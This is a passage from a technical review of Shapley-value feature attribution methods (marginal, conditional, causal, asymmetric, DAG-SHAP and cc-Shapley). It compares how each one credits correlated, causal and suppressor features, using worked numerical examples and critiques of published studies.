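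Aas et al. and Frye et al. favor following the data. Aas et al. treat the conditional expectation as the quantity to estimate and seek better approximations to it. Frye et al. object that marginal SHAP relies too heavily on the model's output in regions where it had no training data.

Conditional attributions are hard to estimate in practice. Frye and colleagues proposed training a second model to predict the output of f from whichever features are present. Under squared error, the best such prediction is the conditional expectation, so this method avoids modelling the distribution of the features. But Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, prove that the second model with the lowest training error averages over rows that match the case exactly, so it has the equal-shares problem described earlier. Strong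 regularisation, which keeps the second model from fitting the training data too closely, may prevent this.

Their example shows how an unusual value can receive credit even when the features are independent. The model is f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, and the case is (3, −3, 10), where f is 60. The model doesn't use x₃, but 10 is so extreme that the only similar row in the data is the case itself. An estimator that relies on similar rows therefore gives an expected output close to 60 when only x₃ is known. If it correctly gives 30 when only x₁ or only x₂ is known, the Shapley formula assigns 30 to x₃ and 15 to each of the others. The correct values are 30 for x₁, 30 for x₂ and 0 for x₃. With 100,000 rows, a simple second model still gave x₃ more credit than the average of x₁ and x₂, while an estimator that samples from a fitted density brought x₃'s credit close to zero with just over 10,000 rows.

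Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose of the explanation. They recommend marginal SHAP, which is "true to the model", for understanding how a particular model works, and conditional SHAP, which is "true to the data", for using the model to learn about relationships among the features and the outcome.

This advice is sensible, but the label "true to the data" is too strong. Conditional SHAP still explains the output of f, not the outcome, so its attributions are true to the data only to the extent that the model is. If the model has missed a relationship or fitted noise, the attributions will reflect those mistakes.

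In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues criticize both versions. They argue that the Shapley formula introduces mathematical properties that don't match what we expect of an explanation, and that the game it solves isn't the problem users have. They advise against Shapley values except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation. Changing the value function can't remove the clash between the two rules, which partly supports their view. But the clash isn't specific to Shapley values, so switching to another method that divides up the output wouldn't remove it either. Sarpong and Commey conclude more modestly that asking which of two attributions is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers, so researchers should report their assumptions along with the attribution.

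### Two compromises

Yeh and colleagues multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input. With a baseline x′ and density p, their value function, Joint Baseline Shapley, is

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_N∖S) × p(x_S, x′_N∖S)

The density p is zero for cases that never occur, so the model's output on them makes no difference. In the example with two equal features and the baseline (0, 0), the method gives each feature ¼ for every value of c, so it follows the agreement rule. It also limits the influence of rare cases. If two models' outputs differ by at most ε after being multiplied by the density, their value functions differ by at most ε. Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function that satisfies such a robustness condition along with their versions of linearity, symmetry and the other usual axioms.

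Unlike the originals, those versions guarantee a feature zero attribution only if both the model and the density ignore it, and the attributions sum to the change in f × p, not the change in f. Suppose a model gives every applicant in the bank's table 100 points. Moving from the baseline, a low earner who rents, to a high earner who rents changes the product from 100 × 0.4 = 40 to 100 × 0.1 = 10, so income gets −30 even though the model ignores it. The attribution reflects the fact that high earners who rent are rarer than low earners who rent, which may be interesting but doesn't explain the score.

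Taufiq and colleagues give an example where the result is exactly backwards. Two features are independent and standard normal, and the model is f = exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model out, so f × p depends only on x₂. All the credit goes to the feature the model doesn't use. (The average of this f is infinite, so marginal SHAP would fail here too, but ordinary baseline Shapley correctly gives everything to x₁.)

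Yeh and colleagues' deletion test on images, where lower scores are better, is consistent with this criticism. For f × p, their method scored 0.207, compared with 0.27 for baseline Shapley and 0.348 for conditional SHAP. For the model's output alone, baseline Shapley did best, scoring 0.504 compared with 0.549 for their method. Their method was faster to train than conditional SHAP, since estimating the density took 74 seconds and training conditional SHAP's second model took almost 50 minutes.

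ManifoldShap, the method of Taufiq and colleagues, averages the output over the same draws as marginal SHAP, but only those that fall in a region Z where the data lie:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z ]

The analyst can define Z as the set of inputs with a density above some threshold, or as the smallest region that contains, say, 99.9 percent of cases. The attributions sum to the difference between f(x) and the average output in Z, so efficiency holds with a slightly different reference. If two models differ by at most δ inside Z, their value functions also differ by at most δ, however much their outputs differ outside Z.

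What ManifoldShap gives up depends on Z. In the bank's table, every combination is common, so Z contains them all and the method returns the marginal values of 12.4 and 7.4. With two equal features, Z contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). When x₂ is fixed at 1, x₁ can only be drawn as 1, and both features get ¼, as in conditional SHAP. The proof shows that any method that keeps efficiency and the agreement rule has to credit the unused copy.

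In the test with a correlation of 0.85, conditional SHAP ranked the unused feature, x₂, first for more than 30 percent of cases, ManifoldShap for 4 percent and marginal SHAP for none. The researchers then made the model depend strongly on x₂, but only outside a region containing 99.9 percent of the data. Marginal SHAP now ranked x₂ first for more than half the cases, and ManifoldShap for about 10 percent. If ManifoldShap had used exactly the region where the original and changed models agree, its values wouldn't have changed, so its rise probably comes from estimating the region.

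ManifoldShap looks like the better compromise, because it at least explains the model's output. But the study measures errors as distances from the original model's marginal SHAP values, which already favours marginal SHAP over conditional SHAP. The analyst also has to choose the size of the region Z, since off-data points return if it is large and unused features get credit again if it is small.

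### What explanations did for fraud analysts

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, an audit from April 2026, tested whether the choice makes a difference to people who read the explanations. It compared eight Shapley variants using two types of model and five data sets about risk, including credit, maternal health and real card fraud. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases.

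Each participant saw the model's score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions and short reasons generated from them. The variants appeared in random order, and participants didn't know which one they were seeing. They decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence and how clear the explanation was.

The table gives odds ratios with standard errors for five of the variants. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, so 1.58 means 58 percent higher odds. The ratios for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

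| Variant | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 |
| Marginal, absent features drawn separately | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.52 ± 0.19 |
| Conditional | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 1.23 ± 0.14 |
| Zero baseline | 1.04 ± 0.20 | 1.20 ± 0.15 | 0.57 ± 0.06 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 1.49 ± 0.19 | 1.17 ± 0.14 |

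No variant reliably improved accuracy, but several made participants more confident, especially conditional SHAP. The researchers warn of automation bias, in which people trust a system more than its help justifies. The evidence about confidence is stronger than the evidence about accuracy. For conditional SHAP, the standard error implies a 95 percent interval of about 0.68 to 1.44 for its effect on accuracy, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

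The usual computed tests of explanations did not predict these reactions. Marginal and conditional SHAP had the same average deletion score, 0.16, and almost the same insertion scores. Sparse explanations, which concentrate the credit on a few features, were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume they are easier to read.

The comparison is least fair to conditional SHAP. To produce explanations within milliseconds, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the attributions. The network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation 80 percent of the time for marginal SHAP, but only 63 percent for conditional SHAP. The reference calculation also only approximated the conditional distribution, by favouring similar rows. Participants who saw "conditional" explanations were therefore often not seeing accurate conditional SHAP values. The researchers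 left out on-manifold methods such as ManifoldShap because they are too slow for this kind of work.

The task also didn't require participants to answer either of the questions that divide the two camps. A fraud analyst can decide whether a payment is fraudulent without knowing which of two correlated fields the model uses. For a fair test, researchers would have to ask participants to predict how the score changes when someone edits a field (for marginal SHAP) or to predict the score from a few known features (for conditional SHAP).

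## Shapley values that use a causal graph of the features

Marginal SHAP describes how a model's prediction changes when one input is edited and the others stay the same. But when an applicant's income rises in real life, she may buy a home as a result, and the bank's model will then respond to both changes. To work out how predictions respond to a real change and its effects, we also need to know which features influence which.

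Several methods build that knowledge into Shapley values. They still explain the model's prediction, unlike do-Shapley and cc-Shapley, which explain the outcome itself.

### Setting the real feature

Tom Heskes and colleagues, in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the value function

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues start from the same expression but use do() to set the model's inputs. Here do() sets the real features, and the absent features follow the distribution they would have after that intervention, so setting a feature changes its effects but not its causes.

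If the causal graph is complete and has no hidden common causes, we can simulate the intervention by going through the features in causal order. The present features keep their values from the case, and we sample each absent feature from its distribution given its direct causes.

In the bank's table, suppose that income influences who owns a home and that owning a home has no effect on income. Giving everyone a high income would make 80 percent of them homeowners, so v({income}) is 74.4, the conditional value. Giving everyone a home would leave their incomes as they were, so v({housing}) is 64, the marginal value. For the high earner with a home, whose score is 78 compared with an average of 58.2, the formula gives

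φ(income) = ½ (74.4 − 58.2) + ½ (78 − 64) = 15.1

φ(housing) = ½ (64 − 58.2) + ½ (78 − 74.4) = 4.7

TreeSHAP's path-dependent mode gave the same two numbers for the tree that splits on income first. This match was a coincidence, because the algorithm uses no causal information. The tree that splits on housing first gave 8.2 and 11.6, which would be correct only if housing influenced income.

Heskes and colleagues split each attribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the expected output when a feature is set to its value in the case and the absent features keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when the absent features respond. If income is set first, the high income alone raises the expected score from 58.2 to 69, and the resulting increase in homeownership raises it to 74.4. If housing is already set, income adds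 14 points, all of them direct. Averaged over the two orders, income gets 12.4 points directly, which equals its marginal SHAP value, and 2.7 indirectly. Housing gets 2.7 points less than its marginal value of 7.4, since the total must still be 19.8.

These values are averages over the population, so they don't predict one applicant's score after a raise. To predict that, the bank would have to know whether the applicant would buy a home.

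### One model, several causal stories

A smaller example shows how much the Shapley values depend on the graph. The model is f(x) = x₂, which doesn't use X₁. The features X₁ and X₂ are standardised and jointly normal with correlation 0.8, and the output to be explained is the one at (1, 1).

For every method, v(∅) is 0, and v is 1 for any set that contains X₂. The methods can disagree only about v({X₁}), the expected value of X₂ when X₁ alone is present. X₁ adds this amount if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so with both orders weighted equally

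φ₁ = ½ v({X₁})

φ₂ = 1 − ½ v({X₁})

| Method | Causal structure | v({X₁}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | any | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional SHAP | any | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Causal Shapley | X₁ causes X₂ | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Causal Shapley | X₂ causes X₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal Shapley | a hidden cause drives both | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Asymmetric Shapley, X₁ first | X₁ causes X₂ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

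Marginal draws leave the expected X₂ at 0, and conditional draws raise it to 0.8, whatever the reason for the correlation.

Causal Shapley values depend on why the features are correlated. Suppose X₁ is the season, X₂ is the temperature and the model predicts bike rentals. The season affects the temperature, so setting X₁ to 1 raises the expected X₂ to 0.8, just as observing it would, and v({X₁}) is 0.8. If X₁ is the temperature and X₂ is the season, v({X₁}) is 0 because changing the temperature doesn't change the season. It is also 0 if X₁ is obesity, X₂ is sleep apnoea and a shared genetic predisposition explains the whole correlation. If obesity and apnoea each worsen the other, v({X₁}) is 0.8. These examples come from Heskes and colleagues, who also derive the general formulas.

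The last row of the table uses only the order in which X₁ comes first, so X₁ gets the whole 0.8 and X₂ gets the remaining 0.2.

All these causal structures can produce exactly the same data, so the user cannot determine which row applies from a sample of X₁ and X₂, however large.

### Causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function and change the weights on the joining orders:

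φᵢ = Σ over orders π of w(π) × [ v(i and the features before it) − v(the features before i) ]

Ordinary Shapley values give all n! feature orders the same weight. Asymmetric Shapley values give equal weight to the orders in which every known cause precedes its effects, and no weight to the rest. They keep efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom, but not symmetry. Frye and colleagues argue that equal credit is undesirable when one feature completely determines another. The two then carry the same information, and a user may want to credit only the cause.

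They trained a neural network on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features in the order. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one of any feature, accounting for about 3 percent of the model's accuracy. This is because sex predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which all came later in the order. Some of this is due to how the data are labelled, since one value in the relationship column is "husband", which records a person's sex as well as a marriage.

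Frye and colleagues reversed the order to test for discrimination in simulated college admissions, placing the choice of department before gender. In one data set, gender affected admission only through the department, and gender's attribution was close to zero. In another, men also benefited from referrals that the data didn't record, and gender received credit even though the department came first. The test depends on the auditor's judgement that gender can legitimately affect admission through the choice of department.

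In a time series, the order of the features is known. For a network that detects seizures in one-second brain recordings of 178 steps, the asymmetric Shapley values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values were spread over the whole second. The sum of the asymmetric values up to any step closely matched the accuracy of a separate network trained on the recording up to that step.

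Asymmetric Shapley values can be fragile when the causal order is only assumed. Suppose a model takes two independent coin flips and outputs 1 when they differ. For a case with output 1, ordinary Shapley values give each coin ¼. If the user declares the first coin a cause of the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½, even if the link has zero strength. Causal Shapley values stay at ¼ each. Asymmetric values also can't represent a hidden common cause. In the earlier two-feature example, a common cause gives no reason to put either feature first, so both orders count and X₁ gets 0.4 for an influence it doesn't have.

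Heskes and colleagues compared the methods on a model of bike rentals, using two days in 2012 when the temperature was about 13 °C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for October 10 and 6,241 for December 3. Marginal SHAP gave nearly the same explanation for both days, mostly in terms of temperature. The asymmetric values gave more weight to season, while the causal values gave weight to both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal values because 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. But the marginal explanation seems accurate for a model that responds mainly to temperature. Their preference is based on theories of how people judge causes, and they call for user studies to check it.

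### Credit for arrows

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object that all these methods split a single total of credit between causes and their effects. In their example, the season influences rain and the use of a sprinkler, both of which make the pavement wet. A model predicts whether the pavement is slippery from only the sprinkler and the wetness. Marginal SHAP gives the season no credit, although a change of season would change the prediction. Asymmetric values give the season all the credit. Causal values divide the credit, so a feature loses some merely because its effects are also in the graph.

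Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows of the graph instead:

1. Give every feature its value from a background case.
2. Switch on the arrows one at a time. Each passes the current value of the feature at its tail to the feature at its head, which updates.
3. Record how the model's output changes when each arrow is switched on.
4. Average over the permitted orders.

The credits of the arrows crossed by any cut that separates the graph's starting points from the output sum to f(x) − f(x′). An arrow crossed by two cuts must get the same credit in both.

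In the two-feature example with X₁ causing X₂, we can write X₂ as 0.8 X₁ plus a remainder, which is 0.2 at (1, 1). With a background of zeros, the arrow from X₁ to X₂ gets 0.8, the arrow from the remainder gets 0.2, and the arrow from X₂ to the output gets 1. Adding up the outgoing arrows of the two features gives 1.8 for an output of 1, because the 0.8 is counted in both arrows. Besides the graph, the method needs a way to compute each feature's new value from its causes.

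In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) aim to assign credit to arrows without this double counting. Their method, DAG-SHAP, fixes the value that one arrow transmits without intervening on the others. The arrows into a feature must join the coalition before the arrows out of it. A feature's credit is the sum of its outgoing arrows' credits, and the features' credits add up to f(x) minus the average output.

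The bank's graph has three arrows: income to housing, income to score and housing to score. If we fix only the first at "high income", 80 percent of applicants own homes while the score still receives a random income, and the expected score is 61.2. Averaging over the three permitted orders gives the arrows 3.8, 12.7 and 3.3 points. For the high earner with a home, the methods compare as follows:

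| Method | Income | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 12.4 | 7.4 |
| Conditional SHAP | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| Causal Shapley | 15.1 | 4.7 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| DAG-SHAP | 16.5 | 3.3 |

Unlike asymmetric Shapley values, DAG-SHAP can add income's direct arrow after housing's arrow, which gives income some of the credit for their interaction. Here that changes the result by only 0.3 points.

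Sun and colleagues tested the methods on one synthetic and two real data sets, measuring each method's average distance from a benchmark attribution. These are the errors when the model is a neural network:

| Method | Synthetic | Census income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal SHAP | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional SHAP | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal Shapley | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
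| Asymmetric Shapley | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP scores best in every comparison, but the benchmark almost guarantees this result. The researchers built the benchmark by splitting each feature into copies with one outgoing arrow each and computing asymmetric causal Shapley values for the copies. Treating each copy as a player is equivalent to treating each arrow as one, so the benchmark is essentially DAG-SHAP. The researchers did not run Shapley Flow.

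The large error for asymmetric values is also suspicious. In the synthetic data, X₁ and X₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 10, X₃ and X₄ each equal X₁ + X₂ plus their own noise, and the outcome is X₁X₃ + X₂X₄. If the network has learned this formula, the definitions imply that asymmetric and DAG-SHAP values differ only in how they divide two interactions, between X₁ and the noise in X₃ and between X₂ and the noise in X₄. That difference averages about 1.6 per feature. The error of 78.92 therefore probably comes from how the researchers estimated the asymmetric values, and is weak evidence about the method itself.

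### How much of the graph the user must know

Few users can draw a complete causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues ask only for an order of feature groups, such as trend, then season, then weather for the bike rentals, and the reason the features within each group are correlated. If a hidden common cause explains the correlation, setting one feature leaves the others in its group unchanged, and the method samples the absent features given the earlier groups alone. If the features in a group influence one another, the method also conditions on those that are present. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) computes both causal and asymmetric Shapley values on this basis.

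Marginal and conditional SHAP turn out to be special cases. If all the features form one group with a hidden common cause, causal Shapley values equal marginal SHAP. If they form one group of mutual influences, they equal conditional SHAP. (The pseudocode in the supplement draws the absent members of a confounded group separately, although the theorem calls for their joint distribution. Software that followed the pseudocode could return something other than marginal SHAP.)

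The method can't represent a hidden cause that links two different groups. Suppose X₁ comes before X₂ and influences it, but that influence accounts for only 0.5 of their 0.8 correlation and a hidden cause accounts for the rest. The correct causal values for f = x₂ at (1, 1) are 0.25 and 0.75. The method would treat the whole correlation as causal and report 0.4 and 0.6, and the user couldn't detect the error from the data. Frye and colleagues advise users to have an expert verify any causal knowledge before using it, which is sensible but doesn't help where experts disagree.

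### Genes and tumour stage

A causal order of the features is at least plausible in some medical problems. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) studied 845 patients with colorectal cancer, of whom 253 had a relapse or other recorded event. They trained a random forest on gene data, tumour stage, age, gender and the tumour's location. They put genes before stage in the causal order because genetic changes are thought to lie close to the root of the disease and to act partly by advancing it.

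They measured accuracy by the C-index, roughly the share of pairs of patients whose order of relapse the model predicts correctly, where 0.5 is chance. The full model scored 0.754 on 169 test patients, and a model retrained without the genes scored 0.731. By this leave-out comparison, the genes add only 0.023. Conditional Shapley values divide the 0.254 above chance quite differently:

| Feature | Ordinary | Asymmetric |
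|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Tumour location | 0.002 | 0.001 |

van de Wiel and colleagues call the small leave-out figure misleading. It does mislead anyone who reads it as the genes' role in the disease, though not a hospital deciding whether to add a gene test.

The assumed causal order, from genes to stage, is uncertain. The gene data are mainly expression levels, which measure how active each gene is, and a tumour's expression can change as the disease advances. More than half of the credit the genes gained came from a summary variable trained to predict stage from expression. If stage affected expression instead, the summary would predict stage just as well, and the asymmetric calculation would give the same result.

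They chose asymmetric over causal Shapley values because they didn't know whether age, gender and location were correlated with the genes through common causes or through mutual influence. They warn against reading their values causally without further assumptions. The asymmetric values measure how much the genes predict before anyone knows the stage, which is useful even if the order of the features is only a convention.

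### Facts about the model and facts about the world

Causal Shapley values depend on causal relations in the world, which Janzing and colleagues wanted to keep out of an explanation of the model. In the two-feature table, reversing the arrow between the features lowers the credit for X₁ from 0.4 to 0, even though the model and the data stay the same. An auditor who sees 0.4 can't tell whether the model uses X₁ or whether X₁ only influences something the model uses. An error in the assumed causal graph would also look like a fact about the model.

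Defenders reply that this dependence is intended. Someone who asks how a prediction would respond to a change in people's circumstances is asking about the world and the model together, so a feature the model ignores can rightly receive credit. Wang and colleagues argue that if we count the causal relations among the features as part of the system we are explaining, the season is one of its inputs, and crediting it is faithful to that system. Heskes and colleagues can add that their split between direct and indirect effects labels all of the 0.4 for X₁ as indirect.

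The reply justifies causal Shapley values for people who ask that question and have good grounds for their graph. But the split doesn't fully answer the auditor, because the direct effects also depend on the graph. Housing's direct effect on the high earner's score is 4.7 if income influences housing and 7.4 if a hidden cause links the two, although the bank's program treats the housing field the same way in both cases.

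## What importance scores say about causes of the outcome

Causal Shapley values describe how a model's prediction would change if someone's circumstances changed. Many people read importance scores as a guide to the outcome itself, so they would conclude from a high score for housing that helping people buy homes reduces defaults.

Neither marginal nor conditional SHAP can show that a feature causes the outcome without further assumptions. The bank's homeowners repay more often than its renters only because they tend to have higher incomes. If the bank had never recorded income and had trained the best possible model on housing alone, the model would predict a repayment rate of 84 percent for homeowners and 75 percent on average. For a homeowner, both versions of SHAP would give housing 9 percentage points, because they are identical when there is only one feature. That score would describe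 the model correctly, but giving people houses would not change how often they repay.

### A simulated subscription business

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP library's own documentation, simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service. They trained a boosted-tree model to predict from eight features who would renew. Because they wrote the simulation, they could compare the SHAP values with the true effects:

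| Feature | SHAP values suggest | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| State of the economy | more renewals | more renewals |
| Bugs reported | more renewals | none |
| Discount | fewer renewals | slightly more renewals |
| Advertising spend | more renewals | none |
| Sales calls | somewhat more renewals | more than SHAP suggests |

Discounts, advertising and bug reports were the three most important features in the model, and SHAP misrepresents the effects of all three.

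The errors for bugs and discounts occur because the model was never given the customer's need for the product. Customers who need it use it more, run into more bugs and are more likely to report them. Sales staff give larger discounts to customers who seem uninterested. In the simulation's formula, an increase of one standard deviation in need directly multiplies the odds of renewal by about 3.5, while the largest possible discount multiplies them by 1.2. The low need of the customers who get discounts therefore masks the discount's small benefit.

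The problem with advertising is different, because the model includes the confounders as features. The company spends more on frequent users and on customers whose product was recently upgraded, and both groups renew more often. Advertising spend summarises these two real causes in one number, so a training method that favours simple models tends to use it. This error is more dangerous than the one about bugs, because a company could easily raise its advertising budget after seeing the SHAP plot, whereas nobody would add bugs to a product to keep customers.

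The model splits the credit for sales calls between the calls themselves and another feature, the number of interactions with the customer. Each call produces an interaction, and in the formula an interaction counts three times as much as the call itself.

The code gives SHAP no background data, so the plots probably come from its path-dependent mode. Switching to marginal or conditional SHAP wouldn't remove the misleading associations, because they are in the fitted model.

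Dillon and colleagues recommend causal inference methods for such questions. One of them, double machine learning, has three steps:

1. Predict advertising spend from the features that might confound it.
2. Predict renewal from the same features.
3. Estimate whether the unpredicted part of advertising spend is related to the unpredicted part of renewal.

For advertising, this gave a p-value of 0.85, so there was no evidence of an effect. For discounts, it still estimated a large negative effect, because adjusting for the measured features can't remove the influence of an unmeasured one. In that case they recommend a randomised experiment or an existing source of partial randomness, such as a rule that gives a discount to every customer above a revenue threshold. For sales calls, they remove the interactions feature from the model, because interactions are a consequence of the calls.

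### When a model's response is a causal effect

Zhao and Hastie showed that a feature's partial dependence plot gives its effect on the real outcome if the model predicts well, the other features block every back-door path, and none of them is an effect of the feature. Each error in the retention example breaks one of these conditions. Need opens a back-door path from discounts and bug reports to renewal that the other features don't block, and interactions are an effect of sales calls.

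The features satisfy both causal conditions for advertising. Usage and the time since the last upgrade block every back-door path, so the best possible model would ignore advertising. The fitted model uses it anyway. Advertising nearly duplicates the information in the other two features, so a model that uses it can be almost as accurate as one that doesn't. "Predicts well" therefore has to mean that the model has found the right function, and high test accuracy doesn't establish that when features are strongly correlated.

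The same conditions apply to marginal SHAP. If the model is a sum of terms, one for each feature, a feature's marginal SHAP value is the height of its partial dependence plot minus the plot's average height. If the model has interactions, the SHAP value also depends on the effects of changing several features together.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask for less than the size of an effect. They want to know whether a feature is a direct cause, meaning that it affects the outcome by some route that doesn't pass through the other features. For a feature that is 0 or 1, they set it to 1 and then to 0 in every case, keep the other features as they are, and average the change in the model's output. They claim that this average is non-zero exactly for the direct causes if:

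- the model gives the exact probability of the outcome for every case;
- there are no unobserved variables;
- no feature is an effect of the outcome;
- the data are "faithful" to the causal graph, which means that two variables are independent only where the graph implies it.

This approach is attractive because the user only needs to know that none of the features comes after the outcome, not how the features influence one another. For example, a biologist may know that gene activity precedes the production of a protein without knowing which genes regulate which.

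Under these conditions, a non-zero average does identify a direct cause, as claimed, but an average of zero doesn't rule one out, because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose half of patients carry a gene variant, and a drug lowers carriers' chance of recovery from 80 to 40 percent but raises everyone else's from 20 to 60 percent. The average change is zero, although the drug is a direct cause of recovery. If 80 percent of carriers and 20 percent of the others take the drug, no two of the three variables are independent, and all four conditions hold.

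Cheng and colleagues tested the claim on random causal graphs with 40 to 80 variables. When the model received every variable, the features with non-zero averages matched the direct causes, usually at over 90 percent. With six hidden causes that had no observed cause or effect of their own, the match fell to about 70 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because the formula, as printed, can never give less than 100 percent. If the formula was meant to give the share of direct causes that the method found, the figures don't account for false positives, which are the main danger when causes are hidden.

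In a test on simulated insurance claims, a logistic regression and a random forest both predicted the cost of a car claim with 98.6 percent accuracy. In the regression, the six features with the largest average importance scores were all categories of damage or theft, which are direct causes. In the forest, a severe accident ranked fourth, although accidents aren't a direct cause of the cost in this simulation. Two equally accurate models can therefore lead to different conclusions about what causes the outcome.

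### Suppressors

Models for diagnosis usually break the rule that no feature may be an effect of the outcome, because a test result is a consequence of the disease. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which patients eat breakfast before a glucose test, against their doctor's instructions:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is 1 for the 15 percent of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrate intake averages 60, with a standard deviation of 25, and is unrelated to diabetes. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. From these numbers, the probability of diabetes for a patient with glucose G and carbohydrate intake C is

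P(diabetes | G, C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4 (G − 0.4C − 109.3)))

Suppose a patient has a glucose reading of 140. If we don't know what she ate, the probability that she has diabetes is 61 percent. If she ate an average breakfast, with an intake of 60, the probability is 93 percent. If she ate a large one, with an intake of 100, it is 2 percent, because the breakfast explains the high reading.

Causal researchers call glucose a collider, a variable that two others influence. Breakfast and diabetes are independent in the population, but among patients with the same glucose, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes. Statisticians call breakfast a suppressor, because the model can use it to subtract irrelevant variation from the glucose reading. In a linear model, adding breakfast to glucose raises the share of variance explained from about 50 to 67 percent.

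Martin and Haufe use the value function v(S) = E[Y | the features in S], which amounts to conditional SHAP for the best possible model. For the patient with the large breakfast, it gives

φ(breakfast) = ½ (0.15 − 0.15) + ½ (0.02 − 0.61) = −0.30

φ(glucose) = ½ (0.61 − 0.15) + ½ (0.02 − 0.15) = 0.17

Breakfast lowers the prediction by 30 percentage points. Its marginal SHAP value is also negative, because the best model's output falls as carbohydrate intake rises. A reader who interpreted either value as a causal effect would conclude that one large breakfast protects against diabetes.

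The example also contradicts some advice from Dillon and colleagues. They suggest that an analyst who is unsure whether to control for a feature should generally do so, because unnecessary control tends to hide or split effects, while too little control tends to create spurious ones. In the example, controlling for glucose would create a spurious effect of breakfast on diabetes.

Conditioning on a collider can even reverse the sign of a real cause's importance score. In another simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both raise two measures of blood sugar, which makes those measures colliders. The ordinary Shapley values for body mass index were negative when the index was high, wrongly suggesting that being overweight lowers the risk of diabetes.

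### Intervening on the context

Martin and Haufe want importance scores to be zero for any feature independent of the outcome, a requirement they call the statistical association property. The simplest way to meet it is to relate each feature to the outcome separately and ignore the others. Breakfast then gets a score of E[Y | C] − E[Y] = 0.

That approach misses features that matter only in combination, such as the two coin flips where the outcome is 1 exactly when they differ. Each coin would score zero. (Martin and Haufe's own illustration, the product of two fair 0/1 flips, doesn't work. The product averages ½ when the first flip is 1 and 0 when it is 0, so a single flip is informative.)

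Their method, cc-Shapley (causal context Shapley), keeps the combinations but treats the feature under study differently from its context. It observes the feature and intervenes on the context:

I(Xⱼ in context S) = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The cc-Shapley value is the average of these differences over all sets S, with the usual Shapley weights.

We score breakfast in the context of glucose by imagining that we set everyone's glucose to 140. Glucose then no longer depends on what people ate or whether they have diabetes, so it carries no information about either, and learning about breakfast leaves the probability of diabetes at 15 percent. Breakfast scores zero in this context and zero on its own, so its cc-Shapley value is zero. The argument applies to any graph because intervening on the context deletes every arrow into it. No context variable can then act as a collider, so the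 intervention can't create an association between a feature and the outcome where none existed.

Glucose keeps its 17 points because nothing in the example influences breakfast, so setting breakfast is the same as observing it. The two coins keep their credit for the same reason. In the simulation with body mass index, cc-Shapley restores the positive sign.

cc-Shapley values don't satisfy efficiency, meaning they need not sum to the difference between the prediction and the average. The patient's predicted probability of diabetes is 2 percent, 13 points below average, but her cc-Shapley values sum to plus 17, so they can't explain why the prediction for her is so low. The method also requires a causal graph, and the analyst has to fit two models for every feature and every context.

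Martin and Haufe tested cc-Shapley on real measurements of eight signalling proteins in cells, for which biologists have published a causal graph. They fitted a causal model to the data using this graph and predicted the level of one protein, PKA. Considered alone, another protein, PKC, has a slight positive association with PKA. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. High levels of a third protein, P38, often received negative ordinary Shapley values, while the cc-Shapley values were again closer to the association between P38 alone and PKA. All the methods agreed on a fourth protein, Jnk.

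This is weak evidence that the cc-Shapley values are correct. The researchers computed them on samples from their fitted causal model, so an error in the graph would carry over to the values. They also judged the values partly by how well these agreed with single-feature association. That measure is one of the terms in the cc-Shapley formula, and it fails for the two coins.

### Should a suppressor score zero?

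Martin and Haufe consider the statistical association property necessary for both scientific discovery and model debugging. The requirement is reasonable for discovery, because a researcher looking for risk factors would waste her time studying breakfast, and a score that ranked it highly would mislead her.

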